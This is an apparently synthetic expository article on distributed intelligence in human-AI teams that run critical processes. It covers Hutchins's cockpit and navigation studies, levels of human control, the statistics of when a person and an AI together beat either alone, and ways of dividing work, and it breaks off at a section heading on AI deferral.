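# Distributed intelligence in human-AI systems that run critical processes

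## What does it mean for intelligence to be distributed between people and AI?

Distributed intelligence is the ability of people, tools and AI systems to solve a problem together that none of them could solve alone. For example, on a hospital ward at night, a nurse sees that a patient looks worse, and a program computes a rising risk score from the blood results. The doctor on call, who has seen neither the patient nor the results, combines the two pieces of information over the phone and orders treatment.

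The idea matters most in critical processes, meaning those whose failure can cause death, injury, the loss of an essential service or serious harm to rights. Examples include landing an airliner, sending ambulances to the right addresses across a region, and matching a face from a security camera to a suspect, where a mistake can do grave damage without killing anyone. People have long run such processes in groups and with instruments, and AI systems are now joining those groups. The basic ideas about how these arrangements work come from studies of crews that had no AI.

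### Where the idea comes from

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how the crew navigated a US Navy ship, the USS *Palau*. Near land, they had to fix the ship's position on a chart every few minutes. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sighted landmarks and reported the bearings over an intercom. A recorder wrote the bearings in a log and repeated them aloud, and a plotter drew them as lines on the chart, which crossed at the ship's position. The task took up to ten people, and no one person determined the ship's progress (Naikar et al., 2023, *Designing Human-AI Systems for Complex Settings*). Hutchins concluded that groups have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from knowing each member separately.

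Tools are as much a part of distributed intelligence as people are. A navigator whose ship has covered 4,000 yards in seven minutes can work out its speed by algebra. He can also lay a straight edge across a nomogram, a sheet with printed scales for distance, time and speed, and read off the answer (about 17 knots). Hutchins, in *Cognition, Distributed* (2001), notes that the mistakes people make in the algebra are impossible on the nomogram. The navigator replaces algebra with lining up a ruler and reading a scale, without getting any better at algebra, because whoever designed the scales did the rest of the work years earlier. Hutchins therefore counts three ways in which thinking is distributed: across people, between people and material things, and through time.

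Hutchins called this distributed cognition. The education researcher Roy Pea preferred "distributed intelligence" because, as he argued in a chapter of Salomon's *Distributed Cognitions* (1993), people do cognition and designed objects do not. Objects can still carry the results of somebody's earlier reasoning, which people draw on when they act. On Pea's account, the resources that shape an activity are spread across people, environments and situations, so intelligence is "accomplished rather than possessed". He did not use "intelligence" as praise, so a crew can show distributed intelligence in his sense and still crash its aircraft. He also set AI software aside in a footnote, which left later writers with the difficult case of programs that produce judgements of their own.

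### How a cockpit keeps track of its landing speeds

*How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) works through a full example from the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized airliner. Its wing is designed for fast flight, so to fly slowly enough to land, the crew must extend slats and flaps, movable panels on the front and rear edges of the wing. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, below which the wing comes too close to a stall, a sudden loss of lift. The crew cannot extend everything early, because high speed puts heavy loads on the panels. They have to make each change near a particular speed, which varies with the airplane's weight. Pilots call this a "killer" item because a crew that misses it can cause a fatal accident.

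The work goes roughly like this:

1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the crew has little else to do, the pilot who is not flying reads the airplane's weight from a display on the instrument panel. Say it is 121,600 pounds.
2. That pilot opens a booklet of printed cards, usually one for every 2,000 pounds, at the card for 122,000 and props it where both pilots can see it. The card gives a minimum speed for each wing setting: 227 knots with everything retracted, 177 with the slats out, and so on, along with a landing speed of 128 knots for full flaps. Picking the right weight picks the right speeds, because the same card carries both.
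3. The pilot who is not flying reads the speeds aloud and the flying pilot reads them back. Each of them slides four small markers, known as speed bugs, round the rim of their own airspeed dial to 227, 177, 152 and 128.
4. As the airplane slows, the needle falls towards a marker. The flying pilot calls for the next wing setting by name. The other pilot checks the speed and moves the lever.
5. On the final approach each pilot compares the markers on both dials with the card and confirms aloud that they agree. At 500 feet the non-flying pilot calls out the height, the difference from the target speed and the rate of descent. That pilot also calls out any speed more than five knots off the target.

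The speeds exist in print, in speech, on two dials and, to some unknown extent, in both pilots' memories. Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to describe the markers as a memory aid, as people usually do, because they don't improve the pilot's memory. They let the pilot look to see whether the needle has reached a mark, instead of recalling a number, reading the scale and comparing the two. The cockpit as a whole stores a result during a quiet period and uses it ten or fifteen minutes later, which is all Hutchins means when he writes that it remembers. Another marker, which shows the target speed, is about ten knots wide at its base, so a pilot can tell that the speed is within five knots of the target by seeing the needle touch any part of the base, although the engineers chose that width for a different reason.

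Hutchins is a qualified pilot and had observed more than 100 flights from the cockpit, so his description deserves trust, though it is deliberately stylised. His study establishes where the information is held and how it travels. He did not measure error rates, and he gives no figure for how much safer the duplication makes a landing.

### Putting an AI system in place of the card

Suppose an airline threw out the booklet and installed an AI system that took in the weight, the weather and the state of the runway and recommended the speeds. (Some crews already get their speeds from a flight computer's screen, but that is still a lookup.)

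The output would now be a judgement. With a printed table, pilots make a few familiar errors, such as opening the wrong card or, probably most often, swapping two digits. The cross-checks catch these because the card shows the weight next to the speeds and sits a few inches below the weight display. With a recommendation, both pilots would set their markers to the same number, and the check on final approach would confirm that they had copied it correctly, but not that it was right, unless someone had kept the booklet to compare it with.

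The system's errors would also be hard to foresee. Modern AI systems learn statistical patterns from training data, and they can fail when conditions differ from those in the data, which engineers call distribution shift. They can also "hallucinate", producing plausible output with no basis. But a strange answer may be a good one, and even experts can struggle to tell. Naikar and colleagues cite cases in which Go and chess grandmasters could not tell, at least not in time, whether a computer's move was ingenious or a blunder. A pilot who received an odd landing speed for a wet runway would face the same problem, with a few minutes to decide.

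If the system also moved the flaps itself, neither pilot would call for a flap change or move the lever. Hutchins suspects that airlines split that job between two people so that the flying pilot could keep both hands on the controls, but the split also means that a second person sees every change. An airline that automated the lever would lose a check that nobody had listed as one. This seems the most useful point in the cockpit study for anyone about to install AI in a working process. Automation could still be worthwhile, since the printed card accounts only for weight, but the airline would have to know that it was giving up this check.

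### Tool, teammate or joint cognitive system

People mostly describe AI as either a tool or a teammate. Calling it a tool treats the skill as the user's and leaves the designer to ask whether the output is accurate and the screen legible. That is adequate for a hammer, but it overlooks how a tool can change its user's job, as the nomogram changed the navigator's. Pea similarly argued that computers in schools reorganise mental work, whereas others thought they amplified it.

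Calling an AI system a teammate fits software that takes some initiative, but it also suggests that the software shares people's purposes and some of the blame, even though it shares neither. Naikar and colleagues expect work with AI to become more collaborative but decline to attribute human-like team qualities to machines. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) uses "human-AI team" in a much weaker sense, for a person who makes a prediction with an AI system's help, so a finding about teams in that literature may concern one doctor and one classifier.

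Erik Hollnagel and David Woods instead treated people and machines as one unit that perceives, decides and acts, which they called a joint cognitive system. They began this work in the early 1980s, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when existing theories of safety could not explain how the operators had become so confused about the state of the reactor. They defined a cognitive system as anything that can change its behaviour based on experience in order to keep order despite disturbances. By that definition, a pilot with a printed card is a cognitive system, the card alone is not, and an AI system that adapts might be one by itself.

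Hutchins traces how information moves within the unit. Hollnagel and Woods focus more on whether the unit reaches its goals and stays in control when conditions change. A study of military transport scheduling that Naikar and colleagues describe illustrates the difference. The machine's proposed schedules were usually out of date because circumstances, including the commander's priorities, had changed. The researchers asked what would let planner and machine keep up with changes together, whereas someone who thought of the machine as a tool would want a more accurate one. They gave the planners control over the assumptions behind the options and let them add their own, and the planners then considered a wider range than they might have alone. A wider range does not guarantee a better choice, and, as Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge, researchers still struggle to get a person and an AI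 system together to outperform the better of the two.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over what an AI system does, though writers differ over the exact boundaries between them. With a person *in the loop*, the system proposes an action, which takes effect only if the person approves it. With a person *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. With people *out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can intervene before the action takes effect. In a cockpit, an AI system might, respectively, propose a flap setting and wait for approval, extend the flaps unless a pilot cancels, or extend them without giving a pilot any way to object.

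Researchers who study human performance also use "out of the loop" to describe a person who is supposed to be supervising a system but has lost track of what is happening. Studies of supervisory work show that people have difficulty detecting and understanding faults in the automation, and so have difficulty intervening effectively. A person whom an organisation's diagram shows as "on the loop" can therefore be out of the loop in this sense.

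Much research on automation uses a ten-step scale that runs from fully manual to fully automatic. Naikar and colleagues think that AI undermines most of this scale. The lower and middle steps assume that a person can judge whether to approve or veto what the machine proposes, which the grandmasters could not do. The upper steps let the machine act alone, which is reckless if it may hallucinate. The argument is strong for the hardest decisions but weaker elsewhere, because many outputs are much easier to check than to produce. For example, a dispatcher can see at once that a suggested ambulance is already on a call, so an approval step can still work in such cases.

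### Does the cockpit think?

An obvious objection to saying that a cockpit remembers is that only the two pilots think, and everything else is equipment. Philosophers have debated this issue using a different case. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, where someone else would recall it. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he already believed the museum was at that address before he opened the notebook.

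Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa replied in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) that using a thing while thinking does not make it part of the thinking. They argued that the marks in Otto's notebook have meaning only because people agree on how to read them, whereas thoughts do not get their meaning from convention. They also argued that looking something up in a notebook has little in common with the processes psychologists find when they study human memory.

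Even if Adams and Aizawa are right, the idea of distributed intelligence survives, because Clark and Chalmers were making a claim about where one man's mind stops, and the cockpit example needs only a claim about the unit of analysis. Explaining why the flaps came out at the right speed means looking at the card, the markers and the callouts as well as the pilots. An economist can likewise study what a firm produces without believing that the firm has a mind. Pea concedes the point about objects from the start. Hutchins borrows a rule from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson that the edge of the unit should be drawn so that nothing is left inexplicable. This usually means drawing it where little information crosses.

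Hutchins goes further, writing that systems larger than a person can have cognitive properties of their own that do not reduce to those of the individuals. A reader can accept his method and still doubt this claim. AI also complicates the argument about borrowed meaning, because philosophers dispute whether an AI system's internal states get their meaning from people the way marks in a notebook do. The practical case does not depend on the answer. Choosing the cockpit as the unit of analysis does not settle who is accountable for a bad landing, either.

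### More than one person and one machine

Most models of people working with automation assume one person and one machine. Naikar and colleagues call such models dyadic and think them badly matched to real operations. The ten-step scale, for example, covers one operator, one machine and one task. Newer research on teaming with autonomous systems mostly uses the same setup, for instance in studies of a driver and an automated car.

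Ambulance dispatch, by contrast, involves several dispatchers who cover different areas from one control room, and drivers on the roads who can see and do things that the dispatchers cannot. Suppose an AI system recommends which vehicle to send. An experiment with one dispatcher, who accepts or rejects each recommendation, might give excellent results without showing that the recommended ambulance was the last one covering a colleague's area.

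Crews also reorganise themselves. Field researchers found that work on US Navy aircraft carriers shifts from a formal hierarchy to flat, informal groupings when circumstances demand it, without anyone planning the change. In hospitals, emergency services and transport control rooms, people step into each other's roles, which they can do because they have been partly following each other's work. It is hard to see where an AI system with one fixed function would fit after a crew has reorganised. Naikar and colleagues want designers to plan for self-organisation, but their worked example is preliminary and hypothetical, so the criticism of fixed functions is better supported than the proposed remedy. Self-organisation also limits how far the existing experiments apply, since results from one person and one machine can only be extrapolated to a control room.

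## When do a person and an AI together decide better than either alone?

Suppose a radiologist reads 80% of a set of scans correctly, an AI system reads 90% correctly, and the radiologist with the AI's advice reads 85% correctly. Researchers would call this augmentation, because the combination did better than the person alone. They would call it synergy only if the combination also did better than the AI alone. Many writers, including Ferrario and colleagues, call synergy "complementarity".

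Augmentation, where a person with AI does better than the person alone, is easy to reach when the AI is the more accurate of the two. Steyvers and Kumar point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024) that people can then improve simply by accepting all the advice, which raises the question of why anyone should ask for their opinion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone give one reason in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024): law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation. A hospital that must keep a radiologist in charge, for example, still benefits if AI advice makes the radiologist more accurate. Where no such reason exists, the test that matters is synergy, where the two together do better than either alone, since an organisation could otherwise just use the better of the two.

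Synergy is a limited measure. It is relative, so a person who is right 55% of the time and an AI that is right 60% of the time would achieve it at 62%, which is too inaccurate for an emergency department. Ferrario and colleagues add that researchers can calculate it only once they know the right answers, so the radiologist cannot use it to decide what to do with the next scan. The combination can also do worse for one group of patients even when the average improves. Synergy also ignores time and effort, so a half-point gain that doubles the reading time counts the same as a large gain that takes no extra effort.

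### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Take a decision with two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows a fracture. If the person and the AI agree, assume that their shared answer stands. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and somebody or something has to choose. This gives a simple account of how well the pair does:

pair's accuracy = P(both right) + D × q

Here P(both right) is the share of cases that the person and the AI both get right, D is the share on which they disagree, and q is the chance that they choose the right answer when they disagree. When both are wrong, their joint decision is wrong too, so the pair's accuracy can be at most 100% minus the share of those cases.

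The AI's accuracy on its own is P(both right) plus the probability that the two disagree and the AI is right. The pair therefore beats the AI only if q is higher than the share of disagreements on which the AI is right, and it beats the person only if q is higher than the share on which the person is right. The pair beats both only if q is higher than the larger share, which belongs to the more accurate partner.

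In the radiologist's case, suppose that the two make their mistakes independently. Both are right on 72% of scans (0.8 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 2%. The AI alone is right on 18% and the radiologist alone on 8%, so they disagree on 26%. The ceiling is 98%, which looks very promising. But the AI is right on 18 of every 26 disagreements, so the pair beats it only if q is above 69%. Tossing a coin whenever they disagree would give 85%, which is five points worse than handing the job to the AI. (A coin toss always gives the average of the two accuracies.)

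The person's and the AI's errors are rarely independent, because the same blurred scan can mislead both. Error correlation is how much they tend to be wrong on the same cases. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always go wrong together. The table shows how it changes the example, with the radiologist still at 80% and the AI at 90%.

| Error correlation | Both right | They disagree (D) | Ceiling | q needed to beat the AI | Coin toss on disagreements |
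|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 26% | 98% | above 69% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 14% | 92% | above 86% | 85% |
| 0.67 | 80% | 10% | 90% | impossible | 85% |

If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the pair can gain at most two percentage points over the AI, and only if they settle almost every disagreement correctly. At 0.67, the radiologist misreads every scan that the AI misreads, so the radiologist cannot correct the AI and the best policy is always to follow it.

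### Merging two judgements by statistics

The accounting does not show how to get q high enough. One approach is to let a computer choose. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people each sort 200 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks, each in four versions with different amounts of extra training on distorted pictures, classified the same photographs. The people never saw the networks' answers.

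The researchers then built a statistical model to merge one person's answer with one network's. It assumes that, for each photograph, both have a hidden, noisy score for every category. The score for the true category tends to be higher than the rest, and the strength of the person or network is the size of that gap relative to the noise. The noise in the person's scores may be correlated with the noise in the network's. A network gives a probability for all 16 categories, but a person gives only one label and one confidence rating, so the model treats the person's scores as unseen quantities that produced the label and the rating. The researchers estimate the strengths and the correlation from photographs whose true category they know. For a new photograph, the model finds the category that best explains both answers. If a person says "bear" with low confidence and the network gives "oven"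 a probability near 1, the merged answer will usually be "oven".

They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a network, against about 0.7 between two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two networks. So a network was a more independent second opinion than a second person. If the person has strength h, the network has strength m and the correlation is r, the strength of the merged judgement is:

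√((h² + m² − 2rhm) / (1 − r²))

Steyvers and colleagues compared a person paired with a network to a pair of people and a pair of networks. With correlations close to those in their data (0.33 between person and network, 0.62 between people and 0.71 between networks), the formula implies that the mixed pair does better than the other two when the network's strength is between about 79% and 139% of the person's. A network that is somewhat worse than people can therefore be a better partner than another person, but a much worse one is not. AlexNet, one of the older networks, was sometimes too weak to help more than a second person did.

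Synergy is measured against a different baseline, the better single member, and the formula gives a more favorable result there. The square of the merged strength exceeds m² by (h − rm)² / (1 − r²), which is never negative. An ideal merger therefore never does worse than the network alone or, by the same reasoning, the person alone. It does better than both unless the weaker member's strength equals r times the stronger's.

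Combined decisions can be much more accurate when they take confidence into account. On the most distorted photographs, combining only the people's and networks' labels gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding confidence from both and correcting for each classifier's typical mistakes raised this to 74.8%. Most of the gain came from the networks' probabilities, but the people's three-level confidence ratings also helped and took almost no effort to collect.

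This is good evidence that combining two separate judgements can work better than relying on either alone. However, sorting photographs of bears and ovens is very different from running a control room. The method also needs past cases with known answers, judged by the same people and the same AI, but in practice software updates change the AI and new kinds of case arise.

### When nobody knows how good the AI is

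*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a decision maker who lacks those past cases, such as a scientist deciding which experiments to run. She knows how reliable her own forecasts are, and she can easily get as many AI forecasts as she likes and compare them with hers. But she doesn't know how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth, because finding out means running the experiments. She wants a rule for using the AI that never leaves her worse off than ignoring it, for any AI quality she considers plausible, and that leaves her better off for at least one.

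If she knew the AI's quality exactly, any new information in its forecasts would help her. Without that knowledge the answer depends on error correlation. Suppose the correlation is negative, so that the AI tends to guess too low where she guesses too high. Then she only needs to believe that the AI tracks the truth to some minimum degree. She can take her own forecast, work out the part of the AI's forecast that she could not have predicted from hers, and move a small, cautious distance in that direction. If the correlation is positive, such a rule exists only when:

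γ < δ × (the share of the variation in her forecasts that is noise)

where γ is the largest plausible overlap between her errors and the AI's (a covariance) and δ is the weakest plausible link between the AI's forecasts and the truth. The more their errors overlap, the better the AI or the worse the scientist has to be. Byun and Wilder see this as a move towards automation, and it is hard to disagree, since the scientist would be relying on the AI mainly because her own forecasts are poor.

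They then measured the correlation for GPT-5, a 2025 language model from OpenAI, and its smaller version. The correlation was 0.96 against 7,383 human forecasts on a benchmark of real-world prediction questions, and 0.22 for forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. They tried prompts that told the model to correct likely human errors, argue against the obvious answer, or rely on different information. The correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, and in that case the robust rule reduced the squared error only from 0.00524 to 0.00490.

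The figure of 0.96 may be too high. The human forecasts behind it had an average squared error of 0.514, compared with 0.25 for a forecaster who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question, so the way the data were prepared may have shifted both sets of errors in the same direction. The weaker correlation in the survey experiments is easier to believe. Together with the photograph results, it suggests that overlap varies a lot with the task and the kind of AI, and an organisation would have to measure it on its own cases.

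People may also fail to notice the overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's advice as independent and so counts twice whatever information the two share. If λ, the amount of overlap, is below one half, the person always does better with the advice than without it, however imprecise the AI is. But a precise enough AI does better alone than the pair does, because the person's double counting makes the pair's answer worse. Precision here is one divided by the variance of the errors. If the person has no prior knowledge beyond their own observation, the AI does better alone once it is about 2.7 times as precise as the person when λ is a quarter, and about 1.6 times when λ is a half. Improving the AI can therefore end a pair's synergy even if the person is as good at the job as before.

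### Does high error correlation rule synergy out?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim to have proved that when the correlation between two partners' errors is above a critical value, no method that merges their answers using their confidence ratings can beat the better partner. If they are right, anyone deciding whether to install an AI adviser could settle the matter by measuring that correlation.

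Guo and colleagues' formula for the highest error correlation that still allows synergy conflicts with their explanation of it. When both partners have the same accuracy a, the formula reduces to a² / (1 − a), which gives a limit of 0.5 at 50% accuracy and 3.2 at 80%. Since no correlation can exceed 1, a limit of 3.2 rules out nothing. Yet in their explanation they put the limit at 0.8 for partners who are 80% accurate, and add that higher accuracy makes synergy harder, so that near-perfect partners need almost uncorrelated errors. They note in a footnote that the formula is exact only for accuracies near 50%. This explains the 3.2, but it also means the formula cannot support the 0.8.

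The accounting above gives a simpler reason for doubt. Two equally accurate partners are each right on exactly half of their disagreements, so the pair needs only q above one half to do better than either alone. Any confidence rating that gives some indication of who is right will achieve that. The proof of the impossibility result uses the same accounting, and in it q falls to one half only as the correlation approaches 1, where no disagreements are left to resolve.

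Highly correlated errors make the possible gain from merging two judgments small, but they don't eliminate it. Guo and colleagues give the example of two radiologists who are each right on 75% of cases and whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 because they trained at the same institution. They say the two probably cannot gain from any such merging. But the radiologists disagree on 7.5% of cases, and if they settle 60% of those correctly, their accuracy rises by three quarters of a percentage point. With a correlation of 0.4, they would disagree on 22.5% of cases and gain two and a quarter points at the same 60% rate.

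Guo and colleagues' data also fit this reading. Among the 4,000 pairs they analysed from the photograph study, those below their threshold gained 4.2% on average, while those above it gained 0.3%, which they could not distinguish from zero. A gain that shrank steadily would produce the same contrast. The researchers' practical advice holds up better than their theorem. They recommend measuring error correlation before deployment and choosing an AI that is confident when right and unsure when wrong.

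### What doctors did when the AI disagreed

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a sounder set of conditions without assuming anything about how people think or how errors are distributed. Suppose again that an answer stands whenever both partners agree on it. The pair then beats the AI if and only if the person is right in more than half of the cases where the final decision sides with them against the AI. The pair beats the person if and only if switches to the AI's answer are right more than half the time. If the AI is the more accurate partner, the first condition is enough to guarantee synergy, because the second follows from it.

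This restates the condition on q in terms of things a hospital can count. Campagner and colleagues applied it to seven sets of clinical decisions, in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and then made a final one. They publish the raw counts, and these give D and q for each study:

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | D | q achieved | q needed | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
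| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 33% | 49% | 56% | no |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 30% | 55% | 68% | no |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 29% | 52% | 68% | no |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 21% | 56% | 57% | no |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 27% | 58% | 55% | yes |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 24% | 69% | 58% | yes |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 34% | 86% | 52% | yes |

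(The "together" column differs slightly from what the accounting would predict, because doctors sometimes abandoned an answer that the AI had agreed with. In the colorectal study this corrected 245 shared mistakes and spoiled 173 shared right answers.)

All three successes came where the doctors were more accurate than the AI, and all four failures where the AI was more accurate. In the failures, the doctors lost accuracy by following the AI too little. They kept a wrong diagnosis when the AI was correct 1,339 times, and gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one only 169 times. In the knee study, they overrode the AI in 440 of 507 disagreements and were right in 202 of those, or 46%. These counts don't support Campagner and colleagues' explanation that the failures reflect a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it.

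Having to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may have contributed, because it probably made the doctors more inclined to defend their own. Showing the AI's answer first could instead make doctors too quick to accept it. The AI was also simulated in all four failures, whereas the X-ray and colorectal studies used real AI tools, although the X-ray result rests on only seven orthopaedists. These comparisons are not controlled, so they cannot show why some combinations worked.

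### What the experiments find on average

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results as different as diagnostic accuracy and error rates, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average performances divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0 means no difference, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

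For augmentation, g was 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person with an AI did as well as someone at about the 74th percentile of people without one. For synergy, g was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the combination did worse, on average, than whichever partner was better alone on the outcomes that the researchers measured.

The average combines two opposite results, the same split as in the clinical table. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research group, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on both. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone.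 At identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but there is another possible reason in the accounting. People made the final decision in more than 95% of these set-ups. Someone who always ignores the AI settles disagreements correctly exactly as often as their own first answer was right. If that person is the stronger partner, this already equals the required q, and any sensible use of the advice will push the pair above it. If the AI is the stronger partner, ignoring it leaves the pair well below q. A habit of favouring one's own answer, like the one in the clinical counts, would produce the split even if people judged advice equally well in both cases.

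Synergy also depended on the type of task. It was negative (−0.27) when people chose from a fixed set of options and positive (0.19), though not reliably different from zero, when they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Critical processes involve many fixed-option decisions, so the negative result is the relevant one for them. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference to average synergy, which was surprising given how much research has gone into both.

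These studies mostly predate generative AI, such as chatbots, which produces text and other content. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October 2026 for experiments with generative AI, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI still did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53. Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so more than nine in ten could not show whether the combination did worse than the AI. Among those 171, the combination again did worse than the better of the two, with a g of −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is informative.

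Encouragingly, the newer analysis found higher augmentation and synergy where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments in which the researchers fixed such a division in advance, too few to support a conclusion. The newer result makes sense if much of the loss comes from having both partners make the whole decision and then resolve their disagreements. But the newer analysis describes the finding as exploratory, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, such as their tasks or participants. The result is a reason to run controlled experiments on dividing work, but it does not yet show that dividing it helps.

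The whole analysis has other limits. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second agent, built on a different family of models, checked more papers and mostly agreed, but the researchers acknowledge that models from different families may make correlated errors. The results also varied enormously between experiments. The researchers estimate that more than 90% of this variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or control room. Finally, the analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so the AI systems in the sample are probably older than the ones now in use.

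### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, accept the numbers from 2024 but reject the pessimism that people draw from them. They note that synergy is well documented when a computer statistically combines independent human and AI judgements, as in the photograph study. The losses appear when people see the AI's output and combine it with their own judgement themselves. Hospitals could therefore avoid asking doctors to weigh AI advice by pooling separate diagnoses or letting an AI pass some cases to a person.

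Berger and colleagues also argue that the experiments gave people no fair chance to become good at weighing the AI's advice. They reviewed how each study in the 2024 analysis's 74 papers was set up. In the typical study, participants came for one session without practice, worked through about 30 cases and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the right answer after each case in any of their conditions. Without this feedback, a person cannot learn that the AI is reliable on one kind of scan and poor on another, and so has little basis for getting q above the required level.

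Synergy was slightly positive in studies with feedback (g of 0.12) and slightly negative in studies without it (−0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper in studies that also showed people an explanation of the AI's answer, where synergy was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may help only when people can check them against actual outcomes, because otherwise a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer looks the same as a good one. This could also be why explanations made no difference on average in 2024.

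The evidence for this is limited. The figure of 0.30 rests on 24 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. It comes from comparing different studies, and none of the 74 varied feedback experimentally, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked the moderators that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded and found the same pattern, which supports the result but is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. They also had case-by-case data from three studies, in which participants learned over time to side with a more accurate AI if they had useful signals. Learning to do this would remove the loss relative to the AI alone, but to produce synergy, people would also have to learn which of the AI's answers to reject.

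Critical processes make such learning difficult. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that feedback helps little if it is late, noisy or unrelated to anything the person could see at the time. A radiologist may not learn for weeks, if ever, whether a shadow was a tumour. A dispatcher learns how long the ambulance took, but not how long a different one would have taken.

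## How can work be divided so that human judgement enters where it helps?

If an organisation cannot count on its staff to learn when to trust an AI adviser, it can divide the work differently. It can assign whole functions to people or to the machine, have the AI pass some cases to a person, collect separate judgements and combine them, or have people correct the AI and train it on their corrections. These arrangements differ in when human judgement enters and in how much the organisation must already know about its staff.

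### Dividing the work by function

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, who were studying air traffic control, drew up eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. They thought people were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement. Machines were better at fast, forceful or repetitive work, at calculating, and at doing many things at once. A designer who follows the list assigns each function to whichever is listed as better at it. Researchers have criticised the list heavily but still cite it. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* attributes this to qualities such as plausibility and ease of interpretation. Some of the entries are now out of date, since software recognises many patterns better than people do.

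*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The designer sets the level of automation separately for each stage. In ambulance dispatch, software might track every vehicle and estimate every arrival time on its own, but only offer a shortlist of vehicles and leave the dispatcher to choose one and send it.

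The main objection to dividing work this way is that automating one function changes the functions left over, as with the flap lever in the cockpit. A dispatcher who no longer plots vehicles by hand still has to choose one, but she lacks the picture of the region that plotting gave her and also has to check the software. Parasuraman and colleagues agreed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They wanted designers to judge each option by its effects on people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answered some doubts about the model's usefulness by treating the degree of automation as a trade-off. Roughly, more automation improves routine work but makes it harder for people to recover when the automation fails. Designers can use this trade-off to identify risks, but it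 doesn't determine how much they should automate.

Work can be divided according to measured errors rather than general claims about people and machines. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) compared a language model with people at extracting data from ultrasound reports on endometriosis. The model got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right, but only 77.3% of the fields that required choosing a category and 80.0% of the free-text fields. Its mistakes with dates and numbers were mostly mechanical, such as a wrong format, which a simple program can catch. Its mistakes with categories, such as misreading a negation, produced entries that looked normal. The paper therefore suggests that people check every category and text field, but check dates and numbers only when the program flags them. This division is sensible, though the program would miss a wrong date in the right format, and a new version of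 the model could fail in different places.

A more general proposal comes from accounting. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) splits an audit into small units of work and allocates each according to how someone would check it. Copying the terms of a loan from a contract suits a language model, because anyone can trace the figures back to the page. An accountant should decide whether a company's promised refinancing is credible, because checking that answer means settling a disputed interpretation. The rule is attractive because it depends on the task rather than on what AI can currently do. But it is hard to apply, since two coders both settled on a single, definite label for only 12 of 20 invented cases. Huang and colleagues call their allocations untested hypotheses.

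### Letting the AI pass on some cases

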